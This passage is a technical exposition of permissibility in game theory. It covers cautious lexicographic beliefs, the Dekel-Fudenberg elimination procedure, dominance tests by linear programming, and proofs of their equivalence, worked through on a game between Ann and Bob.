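Bob is cautious, so for any type *t* of Ann that he deems possible, he must deem (U, *t*), (M, *t*) and (D, *t*) possible. Full belief in rationality therefore requires all three strategies to be optimal for *t*. But M is optimal only if *t* rules out R altogether, and D is optimal only if *t*'s primary belief gives R a probability of at least 2/3, so M and D cannot both be optimal for *t*.

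The same argument works in other games. A cautious player can fully believe in the opponent's rationality only if every opponent type she deems possible is indifferent between all of its strategies. Ann could do this here because Bob's payoffs happen to allow it. If Bob's belief has a single level that gives U probability 1/2 and M and D probability 1/4 each, he expects 3/4 from each of his strategies, so nothing he does is irrational. But his primary belief then includes M, so he must think that Ann is either irrational or incautious. Since Ann is certain that he has this type, she fails common full belief.

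Perea drops full belief in rationality for this reason. He calls the replacement a rather weak version of belief in rationality, because it restricts only the primary belief. Liu finds the same problem in a game where both players get 1 if the first chooses A and the second chooses C, and 0 otherwise. Each player has one sensible choice, but caution requires the opponent to consider the other choice possible too. When Liu applies the usual definition of common belief, which counts everything a player considers possible, no state of the model satisfies common belief in rationality. When only level-1 beliefs count, one state does, and in it the players choose A and C.

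Bob could try to avoid this problem by pairing different strategies with different types. Let a0 be a type of Ann that has a single level and is certain of (L, b1). M and U are both optimal for a0, so every pair in the belief (U, a1) ≫ (M, a0) ≫ (D, a2) is rational. Bob still considers all of Ann's strategies, though not every strategy for each type. However, a0 is not cautious because it rules out R, so Bob fully believes in Ann's rationality but not in her caution. No other choice of types would help, because M is not optimal for any cautious type. The same is true in any game where the opponent has a weakly dominated strategy.

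All of this assumes that Bob knows Ann's payoffs. If he were unsure of them, he could attribute M to a version of Ann whose payoffs make it her best choice. Liu shows that caution and full belief in rationality are compatible in that case.

### Three versions of caution

Bob's attempted escape relied on a weaker form of caution than the one in the formal tests. The literature uses three forms, which differ in what a player has to consider possible:

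- caution over strategies, where she deems every opponent strategy possible in combination with at least one type,
- caution for each type, where she deems every strategy possible in combination with every type she deems possible,
- full support over strategies and types, where she deems every combination in the whole model possible.

Perea defines permissibility using caution for each type. Catonini and De Vito require caution only over strategies, on the ground that these are what affect a player's payoff. In *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, De Vito (2025) likewise takes caution to mean that a player rules out none of the other players' strategies. Liu calls this condition weak caution and notes, in the published version of the paper on incomplete information, that other authors call it full support over the opponent's strategies.

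For example, let a5 be a type of Ann with the belief (L, b1) ≫ (R, b2) ≫ (C, b1). She deems all of Bob's strategies possible, so she is cautious over strategies. But she rules out that Bob plays R if his type is b1, and that he plays L or C if his type is b2. She is therefore not cautious for each type, which would require her to allow for a slip by Bob whatever his beliefs.

Liu proves that, for permissibility, the weaker condition is enough. The proof repairs a belief by inserting copies of its levels, which Liu calls doppelgangers. After the level where a strategy appears with one type, one inserts a copy of that level in which the same strategy appears with the missing type. For a5 the result is

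(L, b1) ≫ (L, b2) ≫ (R, b2) ≫ (R, b1) ≫ (C, b1) ≫ (C, b2).

Ann's beliefs now include both types with every strategy. Each copied level gives each of her strategies the same expected payoff as the level before it, so it cannot break a tie left by the original, and U remains optimal. The first level is unchanged, so she keeps her primary belief in rationality. The method works only if there are no conditions on the later levels. Liu notes that it does not work in general for proper rationalizability, which requires Ann to rank each type's strategies in that type's order of preference, because this order may differ between types.

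Caution for each type also has the technical weakness of treating different labels as though they always stood for different states of mind. Suppose a model contains two labels, b1 and b1′, with the same belief. If Ann combines L only with b1, and R and C only with b1′, she fails the test, but she would pass if the modeller merged the labels. She fails because of the notation, as she has ruled out nothing about Bob's beliefs or behaviour. Caution over strategies avoids this problem because it depends only on her belief about Bob's choices.

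Full support over strategies and types depends much more heavily on the model. If Bob's only types are b1 and b3, then a4 has full support, since its two levels cover all six pairs. Adding b2 to the model removes this full support, although Ann's beliefs do not change at any order. The type a1 loses full support if the model contains any type of Bob besides b1. When the model contains b3, any type of Ann with full support must deem b3 possible and so cannot express common full belief in primary belief in rationality. A theory that uses full support therefore has to allow the unwanted types at later levels and restrict how the player ranks them, as Brandenburger and colleagues do in their work on iterated admissibility.

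In an infinite model, a single type may have probability zero even though the player has not ruled it out in any ordinary sense. Mathematicians therefore define the support of a distribution as the smallest closed set that has probability one. Which sets are closed depends on which types count as close to one another. If Bob's types are the numbers from 0 to 1 and Ann spreads her probability evenly over them, she has full support under the usual notion of closeness. If the modeller instead treats type 0 as isolated from all the others, her support excludes type 0, so she no longer has full support even though her beliefs about Bob have not changed.

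Catonini and De Vito object to full support over types because two models can match type for type, with the same beliefs throughout, and still differ in which types have full support. They want conditions that can be stated in terms of strategies, beliefs about strategies, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. Caution over strategies is such a condition. Halpern and Pass (2019), in *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility Using an "All I Know" Operator*, also report that full support depends on the topology of the type space, meaning its notion of closeness. The objection is strong because a player's caution should not depend on how an analyst arranges the labels.

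## How to find the permissible strategies by elimination

One suitable model of types is enough to show that a strategy is permissible, but showing that C is not permissible required considering every possible model. The Dekel-Fudenberg procedure uses only the payoff table to determine whether a strategy is permissible. Dekel and Fudenberg arrived at it by asking which deletions remain justified when players have small doubts about each other's payoffs. Brandenburger later proved that the strategies that survive it are exactly the permissible ones.

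### The procedure

1. In the full table, find every strategy of either player that another strategy, pure or mixed, weakly dominates. Delete them all at once.
2. In the table that remains, find every strategy that another strategy, pure or mixed, strictly dominates. Delete those.
3. Repeat step 2 until it deletes nothing for either player.

Step 1 is round 1, and each pass through step 2 is a further round. Dekel and Fudenberg call the result S∞W, where W is the single round of weak deletion and S∞ is strict (or "strong") deletion repeated until no more strategies can be deleted.

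In the game between Ann and Bob, round 1 deletes M, which U weakly dominates. It deletes nothing else, because each of the other five strategies is a best reply to some cautious belief. This table remains:

| | L | R | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

C gave Bob 3 against M, but with M gone it gives him 0 in both remaining rows. R gives him 1 in both, so R strictly dominates C and we delete C in round 2. L stays because it ties with R against U. Ann keeps both of her strategies because U is better against L and D is better against R.

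In round 3, we test U, D, L and R again. The same comparisons hold without C, so we eliminate nothing and the procedure ends. U and D are permissible for Ann, and L and R are permissible for Bob, which matches the result from the models of types.

If round 1 deletes nothing, there is no need to go on. A strictly dominated strategy is also weakly dominated, so round 1 would already have deleted it.

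### Testing for dominance by a mixture

To check whether one pure strategy dominates another, one compares their payoffs column by column. Mixtures are harder to check because there are infinitely many. Suppose a player has three strategies, which pay (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) against the opponent's two. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but an even mixture of them has an expected payoff of 1.5 in both columns and so strictly dominates it. Any mixture of the first two that gives the first a probability between 1/3 and 2/3 also strictly dominates the third.

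In larger tables, one can search for such a mixture by linear programming, which finds the maximum or minimum of a linear expression under linear constraints. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance*, give one program for each kind of dominance. Let *t* be the strategy being tested, *u*(*s*, *b*) the player's payoff from *s* against *b*, and *p*(*s*) the nonnegative weight on each of the player's strategies *s* in the current table.

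The test for strict dominance requires all payoffs to be positive. If some are not, one first adds the same constant to all of them, which leaves every dominance relation unchanged. The program is then:

- minimise Σₛ *p*(*s*)
- subject to Σₛ *p*(*s*) *u*(*s*, *b*) ≥ *u*(*t*, *b*) for every *b*.

Some mixture strictly dominates *t* exactly when the minimum is below 1. The weights of a strictly dominating mixture add up to 1 and satisfy every constraint strictly, so reducing them slightly breaks no constraint. Conversely, if weights adding up to less than 1 at least match *t* in every column, distributing the missing weight over any of the strategies adds a positive amount in every column, so the resulting mixture strictly dominates *t*. This indirect test is necessary because linear programs cannot handle strict inequalities directly.

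In the example, adding 1 to every payoff gives (4, 1), (1, 4) and (2, 2). The minimum total weight is 4/5, with 2/5 on each of the first two strategies. Dividing the remaining 1/5 equally between them gives the even mixture. The condition on payoffs is needed because, if all payoffs were negative, weights of zero would satisfy every constraint and the test would classify every strategy as dominated.

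For weak dominance, the weights must form a probability distribution from the start:

- maximise Σ_b [Σₛ *p*(*s*) *u*(*s*, *b*) − *u*(*t*, *b*)]
- subject to Σₛ *p*(*s*) *u*(*s*, *b*) ≥ *u*(*t*, *b*) for every *b*, and Σₛ *p*(*s*) = 1.

The constraints ensure that the mixture is never worse than *t*, and the sum adds up its advantages over *t* across all columns. Some mixture weakly dominates *t* exactly when the maximum is above 0. For Ann's strategy M, the column for L requires an expected payoff of at least 2, which forces the weight on D to zero. The sum then equals the weight on U, so the maximum is 1 and the dominating strategy is U itself. For Bob's strategy C, the row for M requires an expected payoff of at least 3, which only C can provide. The maximum is therefore 0, so C is not weakly dominated.

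The procedure is quick even for large tables. If the players have *m* and *n* strategies, each round needs at most *m* + *n* linear programs, and there are at most *m* + *n* rounds, since every round but the last deletes something. By hand, it is often easier to show that a strategy survives by finding a belief that makes it a best reply. In round 1 the belief must give positive probability to every strategy of the opponent, and in later rounds it may give positive probability only to the opponent's surviving strategies.

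### Brandenburger's definition by rounds

Brandenburger's own definition of permissibility mentions neither types nor dominance. As Catonini and De Vito set it out, it starts with all the strategies of both players and builds up smaller and smaller sets. A strategy survives round *k* if it is optimal under some lexicographic belief that meets two conditions:

- the belief has full support over the opponent's strategies in the original table;
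- its first level gives positive probability only to opponent strategies that survived round *k* − 1.

A strategy is permissible if it survives every round. The rounds match those of the elimination procedure one for one, as the table shows for Ann and Bob.

| Round | First level may contain | Matching deletion | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | anything | weakly dominated strategies | U, D; L, R, C |
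| 2 | U, D; L, R, C | strictly dominated strategies | U, D; L, R |
| 3 | U, D; L, R | strictly dominated strategies | U, D; L, R |

In round 1 the second condition has no effect, so the survivors are the admissible strategies. M fails, and C passes with the belief M ≫ U ≫ D. In round 2 Bob's first level may contain only U and D. R does better than C against both, so C fails. In general, a strategy that is strictly dominated among the survivors cannot be a best reply to any first level made up of survivors. By Brandenburger's theorem, no other strategy fails.

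Both methods keep L, but for reasons that look different. The elimination procedure ignores the deleted row M, and L survives round 2 only because it ties with R against U. In the recursion, M still breaks that tie in L's favour under the belief U ≫ M ≫ D. Deleting a strategy therefore removes it only from the first level of the opponent's belief, and it can still appear at later levels.

Asheim and Dufwenberg express the same condition as a ranking. A deleted strategy must come below some surviving strategy, but not necessarily below all of them. Bob may rank M above D as long as he ranks M below U.

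An eliminated strategy cannot return in a later round, because fewer surviving strategies leave fewer possible first levels for a player's lexicographic belief. The procedure in Asheim and Perea's *Algorithms for cautious reasoning in games* (2019) instead eliminates likelihood orderings of the opponent's strategies, so it can be compared directly with the algorithms for several related concepts.

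### Where the order of deletion matters

After round 1, an analyst may delete strictly dominated strategies in any order, one at a time or all together, and the final table will be the same. Apt (2018), in *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures*, derives this from the fact that strict dominance persists in smaller tables. If a mixture is better than *t* in every column, deleting columns does not change that. The mixture may use a strategy that the analyst has also deleted, but whatever strictly dominated that strategy can replace it in the mixture.

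Suppose two analysts delete strategies in different orders until neither can continue, and the first deletes some strategy that the second keeps. Let s be the earliest such strategy. The second analyst's final table also lacks everything the first analyst deleted before s, so it is no larger than the table in which s was dominated. Therefore s is still dominated in the final table, and the second analyst could delete it, which contradicts the assumption that neither could continue.

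Weak dominance lacks this property, because its one strict inequality may depend on a column that later disappears. Apt gives this example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |

Top weakly dominates Bottom, and Left weakly dominates Right, so no cautious player would choose Bottom or Right. Round 1 deletes both, leaving only Top and Left. If an analyst deletes only Bottom first, Left and Right tie in the smaller table, and the analyst wrongly keeps Right. Similarly, an analyst who deletes only Right first wrongly keeps Bottom.

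"Simultaneous" therefore means that every test in round 1 uses the full table. An analyst can work through one player's strategies in any order without changing the result, provided none of the opponent's strategies have been removed.

Deleting weakly dominated strategies in stages can also remove permissible ones. Conitzer and Sandholm give a game in which Top gives the row player payoffs of (1, 0, 1) against Left, Middle and Right, and Bottom gives (1, 1, 0). Left is the column player's best choice in either row. If Middle is deleted first, Top weakly dominates Bottom in what remains, but if Right is deleted first, Bottom weakly dominates Top. The Dekel-Fudenberg procedure deletes Middle and Right together in round 1. The two rows then tie against Left, and both are permissible.

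### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to keep deleting weakly dominated strategies after round 1. In Ann and Bob's game, R weakly dominates L once M is deleted, so L would be deleted together with C. Bob would be left with only R, and U would then be deleted because D gives Ann a higher payoff against R. Only D and R would remain. This is the outcome of iterated admissibility, which requires stronger assumptions about beliefs.

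Another mistake is to test only pure strategies as dominators. This never deletes a permissible strategy, but it may leave impermissible ones in the table, such as the one that pays (1, 1) in the earlier example. If an opponent's strategy is a best reply only to a strategy kept by mistake, it may stay in the table too.

Allowing only mixtures of two strategies is unsafe because it makes the order of strict deletion matter. In a game adapted from Conitzer and Sandholm, five rows have payoffs (7, 0, 0), (0, 7, 0), (3, 3, −1), (0, 0, 3) and (1, 1, 1), and no column is ever deleted. An even mixture of the first two rows strictly dominates the third. A mixture with probability 2/5 on the third row and 3/5 on the fourth has payoffs (1.2, 1.2, 1.4), so it strictly dominates the fifth. But if the third row is deleted first, no mixture of two remaining rows dominates the fifth, because every such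 mixture has a payoff below 1 in some column. Deleting the fifth row then requires a mixture of the first, second and fourth rows.

Software can make a similar mistake. In *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) tested Gambit, an open-source game theory package, on a small game with a chance move. Gambit did not eliminate an action that always yields −50, although the alternative yields 100 or −100 with equal probability, for an expected payoff of 0. Gambit's manual describes its dominance tests only informally. The example concerns single actions in a game tree, but it is a reason to check any program's output against the linear programs above.

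Analysts also sometimes stop too early. Stopping after round 1 would leave C in the table. It is also a mistake to stop as soon as one player has nothing left to delete. In round 2, Ann loses nothing but Bob loses C, and in other games such a loss gives the first player something new to delete. The procedure ends only after a round in which neither player loses a strategy.

### Deleting mixed strategies as well

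The procedure uses mixed strategies as dominators but deletes only pure ones. Players might also choose mixed strategies, and a mixture can be dominated even when none of the pure strategies in it is. *Iterated Elimination of Dominated Mixed Strategies* (Echenique and Friedenberg, November 2026) gives an example in which the row player's three strategies have payoffs (4, 0, 4), (0, 4, 4) and (2.1, 2.1, 2.1). The column player's third strategy is strictly dominated. After it is deleted, an even mixture of the first two rows has an expected payoff of 2 in each remaining column. The third row dominates this mixture because its payoff is 2.1 in both columns, but it dominates neither of the first two rows, since each has a payoff of 4 in one of them.

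Echenique and Friedenberg prove that repeated strict deletion takes at most one more round if mixed strategies are deleted too. They also prove that the same pure strategies survive each round of both procedures. The steps after round 1 for finding the permissible pure strategies therefore don't have to change.

Their results do not cover weak dominance, but deleting weakly dominated mixtures in round 1 would not save any pure strategy from deletion in round 2. In a finite game, every deleted mixture has an undominated mixture that does at least as well in every column. If the deleted mixture strictly dominated a pure strategy, the undominated one does too.

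Finding which mixtures survive requires one more check at the end. For Ann and Bob, this check deletes nothing, because shifting weight from U to D helps Ann against R but hurts her against L, and every mixture of L and R gives Bob a payoff of 1 against U.

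## Why the belief conditions and the elimination procedure give the same strategies

For Ann and Bob, the models of types and the elimination procedure both left U, D, L and R. More generally, in every finite two-player game, a strategy is permissible exactly when it survives the Dekel-Fudenberg procedure. Brandenburger proved this for his definition by rounds, and Liu credits a later proof to Asheim and Dufwenberg.

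The proof must show that a deleted strategy is never optimal for a type that satisfies the belief conditions, in any model. It must also construct a model in which every surviving strategy is optimal for some such type.

### From beliefs to elimination

Take a type *t* that expresses common full belief in caution and in primary belief in rationality, and let *s* be an optimal strategy for *t*. Because *t* is cautious, its belief has full support over the opponent's strategies. Any strategy optimal under such a belief is admissible, so *s* survives round 1.

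The later rounds follow by induction. Suppose that, for both players, every strategy that is optimal for a type of this kind survives round *m*. Let (*s*′, *t*′) be any pair to which the primary belief of *t* assigns positive probability. Then *s*′ is optimal for *t*′, because *t* has primary belief in rationality. The type *t*′ also expresses common full belief in both properties, because *t* deems no other kind of type possible. So *s*′ survives round *m*.

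The primary belief of *t* therefore gives positive probability only to strategies that survive round *m*. Since *s* is optimal under the whole sequence of beliefs, and the comparison starts with the primary belief, *s* must be a best reply to that belief. A mixture that strictly dominated *s* against all the opponent's surviving strategies would have a higher expected payoff than *s* under that belief, so no such mixture exists and *s* survives round *m* + 1.

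The proof uses the later levels only in round 1. Round 1 requires only caution, and each later round requires one more order of full belief. In this game the procedure deletes C in round 2, so 1-fold full belief is enough to exclude it. Bob only has to be cautious, primarily believe that Ann is rational, and be certain that she is cautious. In a finite game, the procedure stops deleting strategies after finitely many rounds, so finitely many orders of full belief exclude every strategy that common full belief excludes.

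### From elimination to beliefs

Let *s* be one of Ann's final survivors. Nothing weakly dominates *s* in the original table, so it is a best reply to some distribution *q* that gives all of Bob's strategies positive probability. Nothing strictly dominates *s* in the final table, so it is also a best reply to some distribution *p* over Bob's final survivors.

The argument for *p* has a gap. The final table compares *s* only with Ann's other survivors, but an optimal strategy must also do at least as well as her deleted strategies. Suppose that a mixture containing deleted strategies strictly dominated *s* against Bob's final survivors. In a finite game, whenever a round deletes a strategy, some mixture of that round's survivors does at least as well against every strategy the opponent still has. Replacing each deleted strategy with such a mixture, round by round, therefore never lowers a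 payoff against Bob's final survivors. This gives a mixture of Ann's final survivors that strictly dominates *s* in the final table, which is impossible. So some *p* makes *s* a best reply among all of Ann's original strategies.

If Ann's belief has *p* at the first level and *q* at the second, *s* has the highest expected payoff at both levels, so no other strategy's list of expected payoffs can rank higher. The belief is also cautious, because its second level has full support. Two levels are therefore enough to justify any permissible strategy, however large the game.

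Bob's belief supports L if he is certain of U at the first level and gives U, M and D probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 at the second, because L then ties with R and beats C at both levels. The table gives a suitable belief for each of the four surviving strategies, and each type is named after the strategy it supports.

| Type | First level | Second level | Expected payoffs by level |
|---|---|---|---|
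| aU | L | L 1/3, R 1/3, C 1/3 | U (2, 2), M (2, 1.67), D (0, 1) |
| aD | R | L 0.1, R 0.8, C 0.1 | U (2, 2), M (1, 1.2), D (3, 2.4) |
| bL | U | U 0.6, M 0.2, D 0.2 | L (1, 0.8), R (1, 0.8), C (0, 0.6) |
| bR | D | U 0.4, M 0.2, D 0.4 | L (0, 0.6), R (1, 0.8), C (0, 0.6) |

These beliefs are only about strategies, so we still have to add types. At the first level, we pair each strategy with the type named after it. For example, bL is certain of (U, aU) at that level, and aU is certain of (L, bL). Each strategy is optimal for the type it is paired with, so all four types have primary belief in rationality.

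At the second level, we divide each strategy's probability equally among all the opponent's types. For bL this gives 0.3 to each of (U, aU) and (U, aD), and 0.1 to each of the four pairs that combine M or D with aU or aD. The totals for U, M and D are still 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Bob's payoffs depend only on these totals, so L remains optimal. bL now deems all six pairs possible, so it is cautious for each type and even has full support over the strategies and types of this model.

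The same division works for the other three types. Every type in the model is then cautious and has primary belief in rationality, so the routine for checking a model deletes nothing. All four types express common full belief in both properties, and all four surviving strategies are permissible.

This construction puts U at both levels of bL's belief. It can also meet a requirement that levels not overlap, provided that the requirement applies to pairs. Bob can give all 0.6 to (U, aD) at the second level and leave (U, aU) at the first. No pair then appears at both levels, although U does. Brandenburger and colleagues do something similar in their work on iterated admissibility, where the first level covers the rational pairs and the second covers all the others.

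The theorem also implies that each player in a finite game has a permissible strategy, because every round of elimination leaves each player at least one strategy.

### When the model is given

The argument from beliefs to elimination holds for every model, but the converse requires choosing the model appropriately. In a given model, the suitable types support only permissible strategies, but they may not support all of them. For example, the smallest model, with only the types a1 and b1, supports only U and L.

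Friedenberg and Keisler (2020), in *Iterated Dominance Revisited*, point out that the corresponding theorem for ordinary beliefs and repeated strict deletion means different things for an analyst and for the players. An analyst who does not know what the players believe should collect the strategies that are possible in at least one model, and the theorem describes that collection. Other models are irrelevant to the players, because those models may contain types that the players rule out or lack types that they consider possible. By the same reasoning, if Ann is certain that Bob has type b1, the fact that R is permissible in some other model does not help her.

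Brandenburger and colleagues examined which sets of strategies a given model can produce. They call a set of strategies for Ann together with a set for Bob a weak best-response set if it meets two conditions:

- every strategy in it is admissible in the original game;
- no mixture of a player's original strategies strictly dominates any of that player's strategies in the set, when the opponent is limited to the set.

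Ann and Bob's game has four such sets apart from the empty one: U with L, U with both L and R, D with R, and all four survivors together. U with R is not one, because D is better than U against R.

Brandenburger and colleagues, who include full support in their definition of rationality, showed that in any model the strategies consistent with rationality and common primary belief in rationality form a weak best-response set. The set of Dekel-Fudenberg survivors is itself a weak best-response set and contains all the others. They also proved a weaker converse, that for any weak best-response set there is a model that supports all of its strategies but may support others too.

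The type bL shows how this can happen. Suppose a modeller wants to support only U and L and uses only the types aU and bL, each of which pairs every strategy in its second level with the other type. L and R tie for bL, so the model also supports R. In this game, replacing bL's belief with U ≫ M ≫ D breaks the tie in favour of L. But if Bob had two strategies with identical payoffs, no belief could make him prefer one to the other, so no model could support just one of them.

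In the published version of *Weak Belief and Permissibility* (2020), Catonini and De Vito characterise the sets of strategies that an arbitrary model can produce, which they call full weak best response sets. Each set must include every strategy that is optimal for the types that support its members.

### Models that leave no beliefs out

A small model restricts what the players can believe about each other, so one might want a single model without such restrictions in which the belief conditions give all the permissible strategies. Brandenburger and colleagues had a theorem of this kind for each finite number of rounds of iterated admissibility, but knew of none for permissibility.

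Catonini and De Vito supplied one. They call a strategy-type pair cautiously rational if the strategy is optimal for the type and the type is cautious over strategies. Weak belief again means probability one in the primary belief. Their conditions build up as follows:

- *R*₁ contains all cautiously rational pairs.
- *R*ₘ₊₁ contains the pairs in *R*ₘ whose type weakly believes that the opponent's pair is in *R*ₘ.

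A pair in *R*ₘ for every *m* satisfies cautious rationality and common weak belief of cautious rationality. This condition admits type a4, which common full belief excludes.

A model can leave nothing out in two precise senses. A model is belief-complete if it has a type for every lexicographic belief about the opponent's strategies and types. No finite model is belief-complete, because even two strategy-type pairs allow infinitely many probability distributions. A model is universal if every other model fits into it in exactly one way that preserves all beliefs. The standard universal model has a type for every hierarchy of lexicographic beliefs that is consistent from one order to the next.

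Catonini and De Vito prove that in any belief-complete model, the strategies that occur in *R*ₘ are exactly those that survive *m* rounds of the Dekel-Fudenberg procedure. In a universal model, the strategies that satisfy the conditions for every *m* at once are exactly the permissible ones.

For belief-complete models, the proof is by induction. If a strategy of Bob's survives *m* + 1 rounds, then by Brandenburger's definition it is optimal under some full-support belief whose first level contains only survivors of round *m*. By the induction hypothesis, each of those survivors occurs in *R*ₘ with some type of Ann. We extend Bob's belief to Ann's types by pairing each survivor with such a type and each of her other strategies with any type. Because the model is belief-complete, some type of Bob holds this extended belief, and that type weakly believes *R*ₘ.

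Bob's type must also weakly believe *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on up to *R*ₘ₋₁. This follows because weak belief is monotone and each of these sets includes *R*ₘ.

Under stronger kinds of belief, a player can believe an event without believing a larger event that contains it. In *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility*, Catonini and De Vito require a player to consider every strategy in an event before considering anything outside it. Suppose Bob is certain of U at the first level and divides probability equally between M and D at the second. He meets their condition for the event that Ann plays U, but not for the larger event that she plays U or D, because he considers M at the same level as D. He weakly believes both events.

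Monotonicity is also essential to the result for universal models. The proof starts from the finite model with one type for each strategy, in which the strategies in *R*ₘ match the survivors of each round, and then uses a copy of this model inside the universal one. The copied types keep their beliefs, but *R*ₘ grows because the universal model contains many more cautiously rational pairs. Each copied type still assigns the larger event probability one, so it still meets the condition. A single first level can also satisfy the condition for every *m*, whereas the condition called assumption can require ever more levels, which leads to impossibility results.

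### Why belief-completeness is not enough

In a belief-complete model, each *R*ₘ contains suitable pairs, but this does not guarantee that any pair belongs to all of them. The sets shrink as *m* grows, and a shrinking sequence of nonempty sets may have no element common to all of them. For example, no number belongs to all of the sets {1, 2, 3, …}, {2, 3, 4, …}, {3, 4, 5, …} and so on.

Friedenberg and Keisler used this possibility to disprove a widely repeated claim about ordinary beliefs, that in any belief-complete model, rationality and common belief in rationality give exactly the strategies that survive repeated strict deletion. For a broad class of games that includes Ann and Bob's, they constructed a belief-complete model in which no pair satisfies the conditions.

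In the construction, each type is an infinite sequence of whole numbers. The first number identifies the set of strategies that are optimal for the type. The second limits how many orders of belief in rationality the type can satisfy. For any given order, some type satisfies it, but no type satisfies every order because the second number is always finite.

No opponent type in this model satisfies every order, so no type in the model can believe that the opponent does. The model still contains every belief about its own types, but it lacks some hierarchies of beliefs that other models contain. Friedenberg and Keisler also proved that the standard axioms of set theory are not enough to prove that every belief-complete model contains all second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what the opponent believes.

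With ordinary beliefs, the shrinking sets always have at least one element in common if the type sets are compact and nearby types have nearby beliefs. Catonini and De Vito point out that a belief-complete lexicographic model can never meet both conditions, because there is no limit on the number of levels. They therefore state their result about all orders at once for universal models.

The proof does not need a universal model, only one into which a single finite model can be copied. Friedenberg and Keisler make the corresponding point about ordinary beliefs, where a model is rich enough if it contains all the hierarchies that occur in finite models. The players therefore do not have to consider every conceivable hierarchy of beliefs for all the permissible strategies to be possible.

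### More than two players

The theorem still holds with three or more players, by the same two arguments, if players are allowed to believe that their opponents' choices are correlated.

If beliefs must treat the opponents as independent, the procedure can keep too many strategies. Suppose a third player, Carol, faces two opponents who each choose Heads or Tails and who get the same payoff whatever happens. Carol's payoffs are:

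| | Both Heads | Both Tails | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Second** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Same** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Safe** | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Suppose Carol assigns probability 0.45 to the others both choosing Heads, 0.45 to both choosing Tails, and 0.05 to each of the two ways they can choose differently. She then expects 0.9 from Same, First or Second, and 0.75 from Safe. Same is therefore a best reply to a belief with full support, and the procedure never deletes it.

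Now suppose Carol believes that her opponents choose independently and play Heads with probabilities *x* and *y*. Same is as good as First and Second only if two Heads are as likely as two Tails, which requires *y* = 1 − *x*. The expected payoff of Same is then 2*x*(1 − *x*), which is at most 0.5, so Safe is better. Since an optimal strategy must be a best reply to the first level of her belief, Carol cannot justify Same if that level treats her opponents as independent.

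Carol's beliefs about her opponents can be correlated even if she thinks they do not communicate. For example, she may think that they learned the game from the same teacher without knowing what the teacher recommended. Brandenburger and colleagues note that correlation also explains why the original definition of rationalizability, which required independence, differs from repeated strict deletion. Later definitions allow correlation and agree with repeated strict deletion.

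### Infinite games

The theorem is about finite games, and several steps of the proof fail when players have infinitely many strategies. Caution needs a new definition if the opponent can choose any number from 0 to 1, because a finite sequence of distributions can give positive probability to only countably many individual numbers. The usual new definition requires every interval to have positive probability.

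But this weaker form of caution no longer excludes all weakly dominated strategies. Suppose *s* is better than *t* if the opponent chooses exactly 1/2, and equally good otherwise. A player who considers all numbers from 0 to 1 equally likely assigns positive probability to every interval but zero probability to the number 1/2. She is therefore indifferent between *s* and *t*, although *s* weakly dominates *t*. This cannot happen if payoffs change continuously with the opponent's choice, because an advantage at 1/2 then extends to a small interval around it.

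The elimination procedure may also fail to finish in any finite number of rounds. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (Zoble 2025) studies this problem for rationalizability with ordinary beliefs. Some strategies may still need deleting after all the finite rounds, and the procedure then has to continue into transfinite rounds, as Lipman first observed.

It can also be hard to build types for the survivors. In a finite game, one chooses a supporting belief for each survivor separately. With infinitely many survivors, these choices must together be measurable, meaning that other players can assign probabilities to the resulting types. A theorem by Arieli shows that such choices exist when payoffs are bounded and continuous and the strategy sets meet mild conditions.

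Without continuity, whether the equivalence holds can depend on the axioms of set theory. The continuum hypothesis states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Zoble proves that if this hypothesis is true, some game has a strategy that survives every round of elimination but is not supported by any type that satisfies rationality and common belief in rationality. These results are about ordinary beliefs, but the proof for permissible strategies also requires choosing a supporting belief for each surviving strategy, so extending it to infinite games raises the same difficulty.

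## How uncertainty about payoffs makes full belief in rationality possible

If Bob is certain of Ann's payoffs, he cannot both be cautious and fully believe that she is rational. Liu removes this conflict by letting Bob be uncertain about Ann's payoffs, so he can attribute M to a version of Ann for whom it is the best choice.

A game has incomplete information when players are unsure of each other's payoffs. Perea ý Monsuwé's *Proper Belief Revision and Rationalizability in Dynamic Games* uses this idea similarly for games with successive moves. Players in that theory believe at every point that their opponents are carrying out optimal strategies, and when a move surprises them, they revise their beliefs about the opponents' payoffs.

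### Types that include payoffs

In Liu's models, each type has a payoff function as well as a lexicographic belief. The payoff function gives the player's payoff for every combination of strategies, and these payoffs can be any numbers. A strategy is optimal for a type if it is optimal under that type's own belief and payoffs. Beliefs are still about pairs of an opponent's strategy and type, so they now also cover the opponent's payoffs. The original payoffs are the ones in the table.

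Liu's main conditions on a type are:

- **Caution.** If the type deems an opponent type *t*′ possible, then for every opponent strategy *s* it deems possible some pair (*s*, *t*″) in which *t*″ has the same belief as *t*′. The payoffs of *t*″ may be different.
- **Full belief in rationality.** The type deems a pair (*s*, *t*′) possible only if *s* is optimal for *t*′.
- **Primary belief in the original payoffs.** The first level gives positive probability only to opponent types that have the original payoffs.

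The new definition of caution still requires Bob to consider it possible that Ann chooses M under every belief he thinks she might hold, but it doesn't require this for every payoff function. If he had to consider it possible that Ann chooses M with the original payoffs, he would again have to think that she might be irrational.

Liu proves that a strategy is permissible exactly when, in some finite model of this kind, it is optimal for a type that has the original payoffs and expresses common full belief in all three conditions.

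### Copying the types a1 and b1

The smallest model for Ann and Bob had the types a1, with the belief L ≫ R ≫ C, and b1, with the belief U ≫ M ≫ D. To turn it into a model with uncertain payoffs, we copy each type once for each of its strategies and give each copy payoffs that make that strategy optimal. Changing one payoff is enough for each copy.

| Type | Payoffs | Expected payoffs by level | Optimal |
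|---|---|---|---|
| a1U | original | U (2, 2, 2), M (2, 1, 2), D (0, 3, 0) | U |
| a1M | 3 instead of 2 at (M, L) | U (2, 2, 2), M (3, 1, 2), D (0, 3, 0) | M |
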